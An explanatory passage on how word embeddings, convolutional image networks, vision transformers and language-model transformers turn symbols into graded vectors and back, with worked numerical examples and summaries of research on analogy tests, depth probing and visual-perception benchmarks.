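The dot product for "juice" is now 0.075, which gives a probability of 0.519, and the probability for "engine" has fallen to 0.481. When the program later comes to "lime juice", it moves "lime" towards "juice" in the same way. After many such steps, "lemon" and "lime" have similar vectors, even if they never occur in the same sentence.

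### King, man and woman

The best-known result of this work is that subtracting and adding word vectors can solve analogies. The question "man is to woman as king is to what?" becomes king − man + woman. In an invented example, the vectors are man (1, 1), woman (3, 1), king (1, 6) and queen (4, 6). The offset from man to woman is (2, 0), and adding it to king gives (3, 6). No word has exactly this vector, so the program chooses the nearest one. Queen is 1 away, king 2, woman 5 and man about 5.4, so the answer is "queen". (Real programs usually compare cosines instead of distances.) Choosing the nearest word also turns the graded result into a discrete one.

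Mikolov and colleagues tested such arithmetic on 19,544 questions in 14 categories, including capitals, currencies, plurals and past tenses. Each question had only one accepted answer. Their best skip-gram model, with vectors of 1,000 numbers and 6 billion words of training text, got 65.6% right. The mistakes were often close to the right answer. Given "big" and "bigger" as the example, one model answered "larger" for "small" instead of "smaller". Given copper and its chemical symbol Cu, it got zinc and gold right but answered "plutonium" for uranium instead of U.

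Adding two word vectors can also combine their meanings. The nearest word to Czech + currency is "koruna", and the nearest to Vietnam + capital is "Hanoi". Mikolov and colleagues explain that a word's vector is related to the logarithms of the probabilities of its neighbouring words. Adding two vectors therefore roughly multiplies these probabilities, so words likely to appear near both score highest, much like a logical "and". The method is approximate, and for Russian + river, "Moscow" ranks first and "Volga River" second.

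### What the analogy test measures

Both 2013 papers excluded the three words in the question from the possible answers. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, showed how much this exclusion affects the results. When he allowed all words as answers, the nearest was the word in the position of "king" in 93% of cases and the word in the position of "woman" in another 5%. In the invented example, king would be the nearest word if woman were (2, 1). The offset from man to woman would then be only (1, 0), and king − man + woman would be (2, 6), which is closer to king than to queen.

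Linzen also left out parts of the calculation, still excluding the question words from the answers. These are the average results for one of his sets of vectors:

| Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| king − man + woman | 60% |
| king + woman | 31% |
| king alone | 24% |

For plurals, taking the nearest neighbour of the singular was right 70% of the time, and even moving in the opposite direction to the offset was right 45% of the time. Reversing the questions should not change accuracy if the offsets are consistent, but accuracy fell by 11 percentage points on average. For American cities and their states, it fell from 69% to 17%, probably because many cities share one state. The full calculation beat the simpler ones in every category, so the offset does contribute something. But a score can also be high just because the answer was already close to one of the question words.

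Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, found the same dependence on closeness with a harder set of 98,000 questions covering 40 relations. The best vectors from GloVe, a rival method, had scored under 30% on it. Excluding a question's own words from the possible answers also makes some questions impossible. For example, the answer to "snow is to white as sugar is to what?" is again "white".

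The offsets were irregular too. Rogers and colleagues used ten pairs such as "tell" and "retell" to get from "marry" to "remarry". Only "apply" and "reapply" gave the right answer, while the others gave words such as "fiancée", "eloped" and "marrying". A program with one rule for adding "re-" would get all ten right, but these vectors contain no direct information about spelling. Training a classifier on several examples of the target kind of word worked much better across the whole set, so some of the failures come from the arithmetic rather than from missing information in the vectors.

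Their most general objection is that analogy "is not, and has never been an inference rule". Earth and Mars both orbit the Sun and turn on an axis, but it doesn't follow that Mars supports life. The vector arithmetic likewise doesn't guarantee a true answer, and nothing in it marks "plutonium" as a worse answer than "Au". Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017) compared the method with people's judgments of how similar two relations are in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*. They found that it captured some relations better than others, and argued that the geometry of vector spaces imposes further limits.

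### Why offsets arise from counts

*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) explains the regularity with a simple model of text. Each word has a list of yes/no attributes, such as royal or feminine, and each attribute independently changes how often the word occurs near other words. Suppose being royal makes a word eight times as likely to occur near "throne", and being feminine makes it four times as likely to occur near "she". Base-2 logarithms turn these factors into amounts that can be added, 3 for royal and 2 for feminine. With man at (0, 0), woman is (0, 2), king is (3, 0) and queen is (3, 2), so king − man + woman equals queen.

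Real attributes are not independent and real counts are noisy, so the arithmetic works only approximately. The model also explains why the analogies persist even after researchers remove from the text every co-occurrence of "king" with "queen", "man" with "woman", and similar pairs. The attributes also affect how these words occur with the rest of the vocabulary, so the analogies do not depend on the paired words appearing together.

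Some concepts, such as the months, have more than two values. How often the names of two months appear together depends mainly on the time between them. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) proved that this pattern makes the learned vectors form a closed loop, in which December is next to January. The loop appeared in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and also in large language models. It remained when the researchers removed all sentences that mention two months, because the use of many other words also varies with the time of year. In these cases the geometry comes largely from statistics of the text, which very different networks can learn.

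### One vector for every sense

After training, word2vec stores one vector for each word in its vocabulary, regardless of what the word means in a particular sentence. The vector for "bank" therefore mixes its river and money senses, and the mix depends on how often each sense occurs in the training text. Rogers and colleagues point out that even "queen" is affected, because the text also mentions the rock band Queen.

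Phrases cause a similar problem, since adding the vectors for "Air" and "Canada" does not produce a vector for the airline. Mikolov and colleagues found words that occur together unusually often and replaced them with a single item, which then got its own vector. This does not help with "bank", a single item with two senses. Hinton noted in 1986 that a system cannot work out the meaning of such a word separately from the phrase or sentence around it. Language models therefore use context to compute a new vector for each occurrence of a word.

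## Image recognition without hand-designed symbols after AlexNet

A photograph reaches a computer as graded brightness values, unlike text, which is already made up of discrete words. Marr wanted vision to turn these values into symbols almost immediately. In 2012 Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton at the University of Toronto trained a neural network, later known as AlexNet, that worked with graded values until it chose a label. It won that year's ImageNet object recognition contest by a wide margin, as they reported in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012).

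Few vision researchers had expected AlexNet's success. In a prologue to the 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton recall that the leading vision conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that it used neural networks and so provided no insight into how to design a vision system. Like Marr, most researchers at the time thought they had to design such a system by hand, from a detailed understanding of the task.

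### The ImageNet contest

ImageNet is a collection of more than 15 million web photographs in about 22,000 categories. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, labelled the photographs. The contest used 1,000 of the categories, with about 1.2 million images for training and 150,000 for testing. The usual measure was top-5 error, the share of images whose correct label was not among the five the program rated most probable.

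| System | Top-5 error |
|---|---|
| Runner-up, with hand-designed features | 26.2% |
| One AlexNet | 18.2% |
| Average of five similar networks | 16.4% |
| Average of seven, two of them first trained on all of ImageNet | 15.3% |

Even with all seven networks combined, the first guess was wrong for 36.7% of images. By 2015, larger networks and better hardware had cut the top-5 error by another factor of three.

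### Convolution, rectification and pooling

AlexNet's input is a square of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. AlexNet is a convolutional network, which means it applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, at many positions in the image. At each position it multiplies the values under the filter by the weights and adds up the products. Marr's filter ∇²G works the same way, but he derived its weights from a theory, while AlexNet learned its weights by backpropagation.

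AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, so each filter has 363 weights. Each filter moves across the image four pixels at a time, which gives 55 by 55 positions per filter and 290,400 results in total. Since a filter uses the same weights at every position, the layer needs 96 × 363 = 34,848 weights, plus a constant for each filter. If every result had its own weight for every input value, the layer would need about 44 billion.

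The next step, rectification, replaces every negative result with 0 and leaves the others unchanged. Krizhevsky and colleagues found that a small test network learned six times faster with this function than with an S-shaped one. After some layers, the network also pools the results by keeping only the largest value in each three-by-three block of neighbouring positions.

This invented example applies all three steps to a row of seven pixels. The filter has weights (−1, 0, 1), so it subtracts each pixel from the one two places to its right. Pooling takes the largest of three neighbouring results, then moves two places along and repeats.

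| Row of pixels | After the filter | After rectification | After pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50, 50 | 0, 40, 40, 0, 0 | 0, 40, 40, 0, 0 | 40, 40 |
| 10, 10, 10, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 0, 20, 20, 0, 0 | 0, 20, 20, 0, 0 | 20, 20 |
| 10, 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50 | 0, 0, 40, 40, 0 | 0, 0, 40, 40, 0 | 40, 40 |
| 50, 50, 50, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0, −40, −40, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The second row has half the contrast of the first, and its pooled values are half as large. In the third row the edge is one pixel further to the right, but pooling removes the shift, so later layers don't have to learn every position separately. The edge in the last row goes from bright to dark, and detecting it takes another filter with the opposite weights.

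### From pixels to a label

| Stage of AlexNet | Numbers it produces |
|---|---|
| Input | 150,528 |
| 96 filters of 11 × 11, then pooling | 290,400 before pooling |
| 256 filters of 5 × 5, then pooling | 186,624 before pooling |
| 384 filters of 3 × 3 | 64,896 |
| 384 filters of 3 × 3 | 64,896 |
| 256 filters of 3 × 3, then pooling | 43,264 before pooling |
| Fully connected layer | 4,096 |
| Fully connected layer | 4,096 |
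| Output | 1,000 |

From the second layer on, the filters combine the outputs of earlier filters instead of colour values, so each one can respond to a pattern made up of simpler ones. In a fully connected layer, every unit receives all the values from the layer below. The last of these layers before the output represents the whole image as a vector of 4,096 numbers.

The output layer is a linear classifier. It has a weight vector for each category, and the category's score is the dot product of this vector with the image's vector, plus a constant. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. With three categories and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the powers are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

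Training adjusted the network's 60 million weights to make the correct label more probable. It went through the 1.2 million images about 90 times, which took five to six days on two graphics processors. To stop the network from memorising the images, Krizhevsky and colleagues also trained it on shifted and mirrored copies and varied the colours to imitate changes in lighting. They also used a method called dropout, which randomly switched off half the units in the fully connected layers (apart from the output) at each step.

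These choices contain assumptions about the world, as Marr's processes did. Convolution assumes that nearby pixels are related and that the same patterns can appear anywhere in an image. Varying the colours assumes that an object is still the same object in different light. The researchers no longer designed the features, but they still built in some knowledge of images.

### Learned filters that pass on graded values

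After training, many of the 96 filters in AlexNet's first layer responded to edges or stripes of a particular width and orientation, and others to blobs of colour. Nobody had programmed the network to detect edges. It learned these filters because they helped it classify images of dogs, ships and mushrooms. This supports Marr's view that changes in brightness are a good starting point for vision.

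Marr's system turns the filtered image into records such as EDGE. AlexNet instead passes all the rectified responses to the next layer without classifying any of them as edges, so even a weak response slightly affects the next layer's weighted sums. Rectification sets negative values to zero, and pooling keeps only the largest value in each block, but the remaining values still vary in strength.

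An image becomes a discrete symbol only when a program picks the label with the highest probability. The probabilities also reflect similarity between categories. For a photograph of a leopard, AlexNet gave noticeable probabilities only to "leopard" and other kinds of cat.

### Making classes linearly separable

The output layer can only separate classes with flat boundaries. It scores "leopard" above "ship" only when the image's vector lies on one side of a hyperplane. No hyperplane separates the raw pixels of leopard images from those of ship images, so the earlier layers first have to map the images to vectors that a hyperplane can separate.

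A tiny version of the problem uses two neighbouring pixels, x and y, each either dark (0) or bright (1). There is an edge between them if exactly one is bright. This is the exclusive-or problem, and Minsky and Papert's argument shows that no weighted sum of the two pixels can solve it. Two rectified filters with opposite weights can:

| x, y | Edge? | x − y, rectified | y − x, rectified | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
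| 0, 0 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | yes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A cut-off of 0.5 on the sum now separates edges from non-edges. Without rectification the two results would always cancel, since (x − y) + (y − x) = 0. In general, a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum of the original inputs, so extra layers help only if there is a non-linear step between them.

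AlexNet does this with far more dimensions. Backpropagation adjusts the weights of every layer to reduce the output error, which falls as images of each category move to the correct side of the hyperplanes. Krizhevsky and colleagues illustrated the result by finding the training images whose 4,096-number vectors were closest to those of five test images. For an elephant, the nearest images were of elephants in various poses, even though their pixels were generally not similar. Marr had doubted that measurements of such varied images would ever form useful clusters. But five examples do not measure how well the classes separate, and the error on first guesses shows that the separation was far from complete for new images. Removing any of the middle layers made about 2% more of the first guesses wrong, so depth mattered too.

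### Vision transformers

Many newer systems use a vision transformer, which Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced in 2020. A common version cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 14 by 14 patches. Each of the 196 patches has 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. The network multiplies these by learned weights to get a vector, also of 768 numbers, and adds information about the patch's position. The vectors then pass through 12 layers that use attention, an operation that updates each patch's vector with information from all the others. Attention can combine distant parts of an image in the first layer, whereas AlexNet's filters could do so only after several layers.

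A language model can take in such vectors alongside text. Developers commonly add learned weights that convert each patch's vector to the length of the model's word embeddings, and the model then processes patches and words in one sequence. A word's first vector comes from a fixed table, as each person's did in Hinton's family network. In this design, a patch's vector is instead computed from its pixels, so making one pixel slightly brighter changes the vector slightly. The language model can thus answer a question about a photograph that no person or earlier program has described in symbols.

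### Reading depth and surface orientation from activations

Marr designed his 2½-D sketch to represent the depth and orientation of surfaces. Vision transformers are not designed to do this, but researchers can test whether a transformer's activations contain the same information. They freeze the network's weights and train a small additional model, called a probe, to predict depth from the activations.

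El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*, compared networks that had learned from images in different ways. Some of the networks are self-supervised, which means they learn from images without labels. For photographs of rooms, the probe predicted each pixel's distance and the direction the surface faced there. The table shows how often the predicted depth was within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth, and how often the predicted orientation was within 11.25 degrees of the true orientation.

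| Network | What it learned to do | Depth | Orientation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 (self-supervised) | give matching outputs for different crops of an image | 93% | 62% |
| MAE (self-supervised) | fill in hidden patches | 68% | 45% |
| DeiT III | name the category | 87% | 40% |
| Stable Diffusion | generate images from text | 83% | 58% |
| CLIP | match images with captions | 52% | 29% |

DINOv2 performed nearly as well as systems built for these tasks. CLIP's activations seemed to contain little more than general expectations, such as that the floor at the bottom of a picture is near. Training on captions does not by itself explain this, because a version of CLIP with a convolutional network instead of a transformer scored 78% on depth. El Banani and colleagues found no single factor that explained it.

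Their probe was a non-linear network that combined several layers, so it could have computed part of the answer itself. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) uses a stricter test that requires depth to be a weighted sum of the numbers in each patch's vector. The paper argues that this works only if the vectors change smoothly within a surface and sharply where one object hides another. Marr's sketch combined graded values with sharp boundaries in the same way.

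In *From Edges to Depth*, Sanghavi (2026) used linear probes, each with 768 weights and a constant, on every layer of a vision transformer trained only to classify images. The probes estimated depth most accurately in the middle layers, with an average error of 0.875 metres. This was a real but modest improvement over the error of about 1.1 metres for the same network with random weights. Other probes detected whether a patch contained the boundary of an object. They were close to their best score by layer 3, whereas the depth error had barely fallen by then and dropped sharply at layer 4. Edges thus became readable before depth, as in Marr's stages. Sanghavi places the peak for depth at layer 8, but the estimates were equally accurate at layer 5.

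Sanghavi also removed from each vector its component in the direction that the depth probe reads. At layer 8, the error rose from 0.875 to 1.6 metres, while removing a random direction made almost no difference. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because a linear probe reads only one direction and without it must predict the same depth for every patch, even if the vectors still contain other information about depth. Sanghavi then replaced only this component with the one from another image. In the middle layers, 76% of the effect on the probe's predictions remained one layer later, but the effect of changes to early layers almost disappeared within two layers. The network seems to recompute depth at successive layers rather than just carry it forward. Neither test shows that the network uses depth to name categories.

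By Marr's definition, a representation makes information explicit if it makes the information easy to use. A linear probe tests for something similar, because it extracts information with a weighted sum, which is about the simplest operation a later layer could perform. But the networks have no equivalent of Marr's 3-D model, which describes an object independently of the viewer's position. El Banani and colleagues matched points on the same object across two photographs by finding the most similar vectors. With DINOv2, about 91% of the matches were correct when the viewpoints differed by less than 30 degrees, but only 32% were correct when they differed by 90 to 120 degrees. With Stable Diffusion, a common mistake was to match one leg of a chair with a different leg in a similar part of the picture.

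### Weaknesses in visual perception

Image recognition networks have long been sensitive to viewpoint. In *Limitations of Deep Learning for Vision, and How We Might Fix Them* (The Gradient, 2019), Alan Yuille and Chenxi Liu reported that one network's score for detecting a sofa varied from 0.1 to 1.0 depending on the camera's position. Another network mistook a monkey for a human after someone pasted a guitar into the picture, probably because people hold guitars more often than monkeys do. Yuille and Liu argued that no dataset could cover all possible combinations of objects, and that vision would also need models with explicit parts and rules for combining them.

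Today's models are much better but still make mistakes that surprise people. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 language models on 544 questions that are easy for humans, such as counting the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them, or naming the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with these questions than with text and symbols, which suggests that the visual information they needed often never reached the reasoning.

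The 73% is a share of the errors, not an error rate. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to answer correctly on every repeated try and every close variant of a question. Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so it exaggerates how often models fail at simple tasks in general.

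Other tests point to the same weakness. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found that models failed consistently on a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) examined 8,573 failed attempts by 24 models. It attributed 53% to errors of perception, such as misjudging which way something faces, and 41% to wrong inferences about things the picture does not show, such as objects behind an obstacle. Only 5% were errors of logic.

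People do not always do better, though. *FlowBench* (2026) includes questions about which objects are closest to one another and how many lie within a certain distance. In FlowBench-Real, one part of the benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat people in every category. It answered 94.2% of the questions about relations correctly, against 87.2% for people, and 85.6% of those about distance thresholds, against 71.3%. In the simulated part, people beat all the base models. The comparison is rough because people and models answered different subsets of the questions. But GPT-6 Astra reached its FlowBench-Real scores without three-dimensional input or any module built for geometry.

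## How a transformer turns tokens into vectors and back

A language model starts with discrete text, unlike an image network such as AlexNet, which starts with graded values and ends with a discrete label. The language model turns the text into vectors in its first step, and the result becomes discrete again only when a program picks the next token.

The network in between is nearly always some form of transformer. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues designed it at Google for machine translation and described it in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). The first half processed the source sentence, and the second half produced the translation one token at a time. Many language models keep only the second half, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues explain in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021).

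Two Chinese models from 2026 show how large transformers have become. Their developers published the weights, so the dimensions are known. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion weights, and the model card *Kimi K3* describes one by Moonshot AI with 2.8 trillion. SemiAnalysis gives the exact size of Kimi K3's vocabulary, taken from the model's configuration file.

| | Original transformer | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Kimi K3 |
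|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers in each token's vector | 512 | 7,168 | 7,168 |
| Layers | 6 in each half | 61 | 93 |
| Tokens in the vocabulary | about 37,000 | about 128,000 | 163,840 |

Moonshot has since released the weights of a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

### Splitting text into tokens

A program called a tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens. Many tokenizers get their vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly joins the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token.

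Suppose a tiny training text contains "bank" five times, "ban" twice and "tan" three times. The pair a + n occurs ten times, more than any other, so "an" becomes the first new token. The most frequent pair is then b + an, with seven occurrences, and after that ban + k, with five. After these three steps "bank" is a single token, while "tan" is still t + an. A new word such as "banker" becomes bank + e + r. A tokenizer that starts with all 256 possible bytes can encode any text, including misspellings and languages that were not in its training text.

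The developers decide when to stop joining. A larger vocabulary makes texts shorter but requires larger tables of weights. For Icelandic, *Beyond IceBERT* (2026) reports a tokenizer with 32,768 tokens that uses 1.54 tokens per word. A vocabulary of 50,000 trained on the same text would have made texts only 3.9% shorter. Among the models listed in *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026), vocabularies range from 32,000 tokens for Llama 2 (2023) to 201,088 for OpenAI's gpt-oss (2025).

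Each token has a number, which works as a pure symbol and shows nothing about which tokens are related.

### Embeddings and positions

The model uses the token's number once, to look up a row in a table of learned weights called the embedding table, W_E:

x = row t of W_E

Here t is the token's number and x is its embedding, a vector of 7,168 numbers in Kimi K3. The lookup works like the first step of Hinton's family network and lets related tokens have similar vectors.

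In a small model, such tables take up most of the weights. Pythia-70m has about 70 million weights, and its input and output tables contain 51.5 million of them, calculated from the dimensions in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026). Kimi K3's embedding table has 1.17 billion weights, but that is only 0.04% of the model's total.

The embedding of "dog" is the same at the start of a sentence as at the end, so the model also needs information about word order. Vaswani and colleagues added a second vector to each embedding, calculated from the token's position p:

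PE(p, 2i) = sin(p / 10000^(2i/d))

PE(p, 2i + 1) = cos(p / 10000^(2i/d))

In these formulas, d is the size of the vector and i counts its pairs of numbers, starting from 0. The first pair completes a cycle about every 6.3 tokens. Each later pair takes longer, up to nearly 63,000 tokens.

Many newer models, including DeepSeek-V4, use rotary position embedding instead. It rotates pairs of numbers in the vectors that attention compares, by an angle proportional to the token's position, and leaves the embeddings unchanged. At 30 degrees per position, for example, a vector at position 5 turns by 150 degrees and one at position 3 by 90. This changes the angle between them by 60 degrees, as it would at positions 105 and 103. The rotation's effect on the comparison therefore depends only on how far apart the tokens are.

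### Attention, with two kinds of bank

Word2vec gave "bank" one vector for all its senses. In a transformer, attention updates the vector of each token with information from other tokens. It first computes three new vectors from each token's vector x:

q = xW_Q, k = xW_K, v = xW_V

W_Q, W_K and W_V are matrices, or tables of learned weights. Multiplying x by a matrix gives a new vector in which every number is a weighted sum of the numbers in x. The query q represents what a token needs from the others, the key k determines how well a token matches a query, and the value v is what the token passes on. Token i compares its query with the key of every token j, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

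s(i,j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d_k

a(i,j) = exp(s(i,j)) / the sum of exp(s(i,m)) over all tokens m

In these formulas, d_k is the number of dimensions in a query or key. Vaswani and colleagues divide by its square root because dot products of long vectors tend to be large. A large score would give one token nearly all the weight, and training would then have almost no slope to follow. The output for token i is the weighted sum of the values:

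output(i) = the sum of a(i,j) × v(j) over all tokens j

This example uses the prompts "river bank" and "money bank", with invented two-dimensional vectors, and leaves out position. In both prompts, "bank" starts at (0.5, 0.5), its query is (2, 0), and its key and value are each (0, 1). "River" and "money" have the same key, (1, 0), but the value is (1, 0) for "river" and (−1, 0) for "money".

| Step | "river bank" | "money bank" |
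|---|---|---|
| Score of the first word | 2 / √2 = 1.41 | 2 / √2 = 1.41 |
| Score of "bank" itself | 0 | 0 |
| Attention weights | 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.80 and 0.20 |
| Weighted sum of values | (0.80, 0.20) | (−0.80, 0.20) |
| Sum added to (0.5, 0.5) | (1.30, 0.70) | (−0.30, 0.70) |

The same token now has a different vector in each prompt, and a vertical line at 0.5 separates the two. The attention weights are identical in both prompts, so the difference comes entirely from the values. Elhage and colleagues describe attention as moving information from one token to another, and point out that where the information comes from is separate from what is moved. Queries and keys determine the source, and values determine the content.

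Each layer carries out this calculation several times in parallel, and each copy, called a head, uses different matrices. The original transformer had eight heads per layer, each with queries and keys of 64 numbers. A further matrix, W_O, converted their outputs back to vectors of 512 numbers. Different heads can give weight to different tokens, such as the subject of a verb or an earlier occurrence of the same word.

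A language model also blocks attention to later tokens, because it has to predict them. So in "the bank of the river", the vector for "bank" contains nothing about the river. The vector for "river" can include information about both words, and the model can use it to predict what follows.

### The feed-forward layer

After attention, a feed-forward layer processes each token's vector separately. The version in the original transformer is a small two-layer network:

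FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

The matrix W₁ expands the vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, one for each inner unit, and b₁ adds a constant to each. The function max(0, …) is the rectification that AlexNet uses. W₂ and b₂ turn the result back into 512 numbers. Newer models mostly replace rectification with smoother functions that serve the same purpose.

Suppose one inner unit has the weights (1, 0) and the constant −0.5, and W₂ adds its output to the second number of the token's vector. For "river bank" the unit gives 1.30 − 0.5 = 0.80, so the vector becomes (1.30, 1.50). For "money bank" it gives −0.30 − 0.5 = −0.80, which rectification turns into 0, so the vector stays at (−0.30, 0.70). The unit has changed the vector only for the river sense of "bank". In a real model, such a change could add information about mud or flooding.

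### The residual stream

Both kinds of layer add their output to the token's vector instead of replacing it. The small model in *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) has the now common form, in which each block makes two updates:

x ← x + attention(norm(x))

x ← x + FFN(norm(x))

The function norm rescales the vector so that its numbers stay in a similar range from layer to layer. The example with "bank" omits this step too. Elhage and colleagues call the running total the residual stream. It is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. For "river bank", the sum is (0.5, 0.5) + (0.80, 0.20) + (0, 0.80) = (1.30, 1.50).

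Because the layers only add to the stream, information stays there until another layer cancels it. A layer near the top can still use the original embedding or the output of a layer near the bottom. Different layers can also use different directions in the space, which is one reason researchers look for directions that correspond to concepts. But space is limited, because dozens of layers share the stream and a single feed-forward layer typically has four times as many inner units as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues found hints that some units and heads free up space by writing the negative of what is already there.

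The newest large models have modified the plain sum. DeepSeek-V4 keeps four parallel streams for each token and mixes them at every layer, using nonnegative weights that add up to 1 so that the mixing cannot make the values grow out of control. Kimi K3 divides its 93 layers into eight blocks. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) explains that each layer's input is a weighted combination of the embedding, the summaries of earlier blocks and the current block's running total. The weights depend on the vectors, so a layer can draw on one earlier block more than another.

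### Why some steps must be non-linear

A step is linear if every number it produces is a fixed weighted sum of its inputs, ignoring added constants.

| Step | Linear? |
|---|---|
| Looking up the embedding, as a one-hot vector times W_E | yes |
| Computing queries, keys and values | yes |
| Computing the attention weights | no |
| Adding up the values with given weights | yes |
| Rectification in the feed-forward layer | no |
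| Adding to the residual stream | yes |
| Normalisation | no |
| Computing output scores | yes |
| Softmax and sampling | no |

Without non-linear steps, the layers would collapse into a single weighted sum, as they would in AlexNet, and each word would always shift a score by the same amount. If the score measures how favourable a review is, "not" has to lower it before "good" and raise it before "bad", which no fixed amount can do. This is the exclusive-or problem again, with words as inputs. According to the universal approximation theorem of 1989, a network with enough non-linear units can approximate any continuous function. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) cites this theorem as the mathematical assurance behind neural networks.

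Another reason the attention weights must be non-linear is that the useful word isn't always the same distance away. In "river bank", a fixed weight of 0.80 on the previous word would have worked just as well. But in "the river had burst its bank", the useful word is four places back, and in another sentence it might be forty. Since the weights depend on the queries and keys, "river" can get a large weight however far back it is.

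### Output scores and sampling

To predict the next token, the model takes the final vector x of the last token in the prompt and compares it with an output vector for every token in the vocabulary. These vectors are the columns of another matrix, W_U, called the unembedding. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

z = xW_U

p(t) = exp(z(t) / T) / the sum of exp(z(u) / T) over all tokens u

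Here z(t) is the score of token t, and T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, "flooded", "lent" and "is", with output vectors (1, 1), (−1, 1) and (0, 1). With T = 1, the two final vectors of "bank" give these results:

| Next token | Score after "river bank" | Probability | Score after "money bank" | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flooded | 2.80 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
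| lent | 0.20 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| is | 1.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.32 |

A program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. A lower temperature makes likely tokens even likelier. With T = 0.5, the probability of "flooded" after "river bank" rises from 0.74 to 0.93. With another setting, top-p, the program keeps only the most probable tokens, adding them in order until their total probability reaches p. With p = 0.9, it would keep "flooded" and "is" and never draw "lent". Moonshot tested Kimi K3 with a temperature of 1 throughout, and a top-p of 0.95 for single-step tasks.

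Sampling turns the graded result into a symbol. If the program draws "is", the model's next input is the embedding of "is", whether that token's probability was 0.20 or 0.99. The program adds the new token to the prompt and repeats the process for the next one. In Marr's theory and in Shakey, discrete symbols came after perception, and later steps worked on them. In a transformer, the input and output are symbols, and most of the computation between them is arithmetic on graded values.

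In the first and longest stage of training, the model gets real text and computes probabilities for each next token, without sampling. The error is −log p, where p is the probability it gave the token that actually comes next. After "river bank", the error is 0.30 if that token is "flooded" and 2.90 if it is "lent". Backpropagation then adjusts all the weights, including the embedding table. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion tokens of text this way. Separating the two senses of "bank" reduces the error, so the model can learn to do it without labels for the senses.

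### Discrete choices inside the network

Some of the computation between the embedding and the sampled token is all-or-nothing. DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 replace most or all of their feed-forward layers with a mixture of experts, a large set of smaller feed-forward networks of which only a few process each token. Kimi K3 selects 16 of 896 experts and DeepSeek-V4-Pro selects 6 of 384, in addition to one or two that process every token. An expert that narrowly misses selection contributes nothing, much as a reading that narrowly missed a cut-off would not become a proposition in a logic program.

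In most layers the selection depends on the token's vector, so "bank" can go to different experts in its two senses. In the first three layers of DeepSeek-V4, however, a fixed rule assigns experts using only the token's number in the vocabulary, so "bank" goes to the same experts in every sentence. These layers combine a symbolic lookup with arithmetic on vectors.

DeepSeek-V4 also makes discrete choices in attention. Ordinary attention compares each token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens, or about 500 billion comparisons per head for a text of a million tokens. Many of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's layers first combine the keys and values of every four tokens into one entry. Each token then attends only to the 1,024 highest-scoring entries and the 128 most recent tokens.

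These selections greatly reduce computation. They also make "continuous in the middle" a less exact description of the newest models than of the original transformer. The newest models are still not logic programs, because the selected experts and entries produce graded vectors, which the model adds together with graded weights.

### Reasoning through written tokens

A model applies a fixed number of layers for each token it produces. Information only moves upwards through these layers, so layer 10 can use what the first nine layers computed for earlier tokens, but not what layer 90 computed. Information from the top of the network returns to the bottom only through the sampled token, which becomes part of the next input.

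When a language model writes out its reasoning, a practice known as chain of thought, the tokens it writes become part of its input. To multiply 17 by 24, a model can write that 17 × 20 is 340 and that 17 × 4 is 68. The first layer can then use both results, and the model only has to add them. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares the written steps to a scratchpad and notes that even the best models cannot solve a complex problem in a single step.

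An example in Moonshot's instructions for Kimi K3 shows how text serves as the model's memory. A user asks for three random numbers. In its reasoning, the model lists five numbers (473, 921, 235, 215 and 222), then gives the user the first three. When the user asks for the other two, the model should answer 215 and 222, but it can do so only if the developer's program sends the earlier reasoning back along with the conversation.

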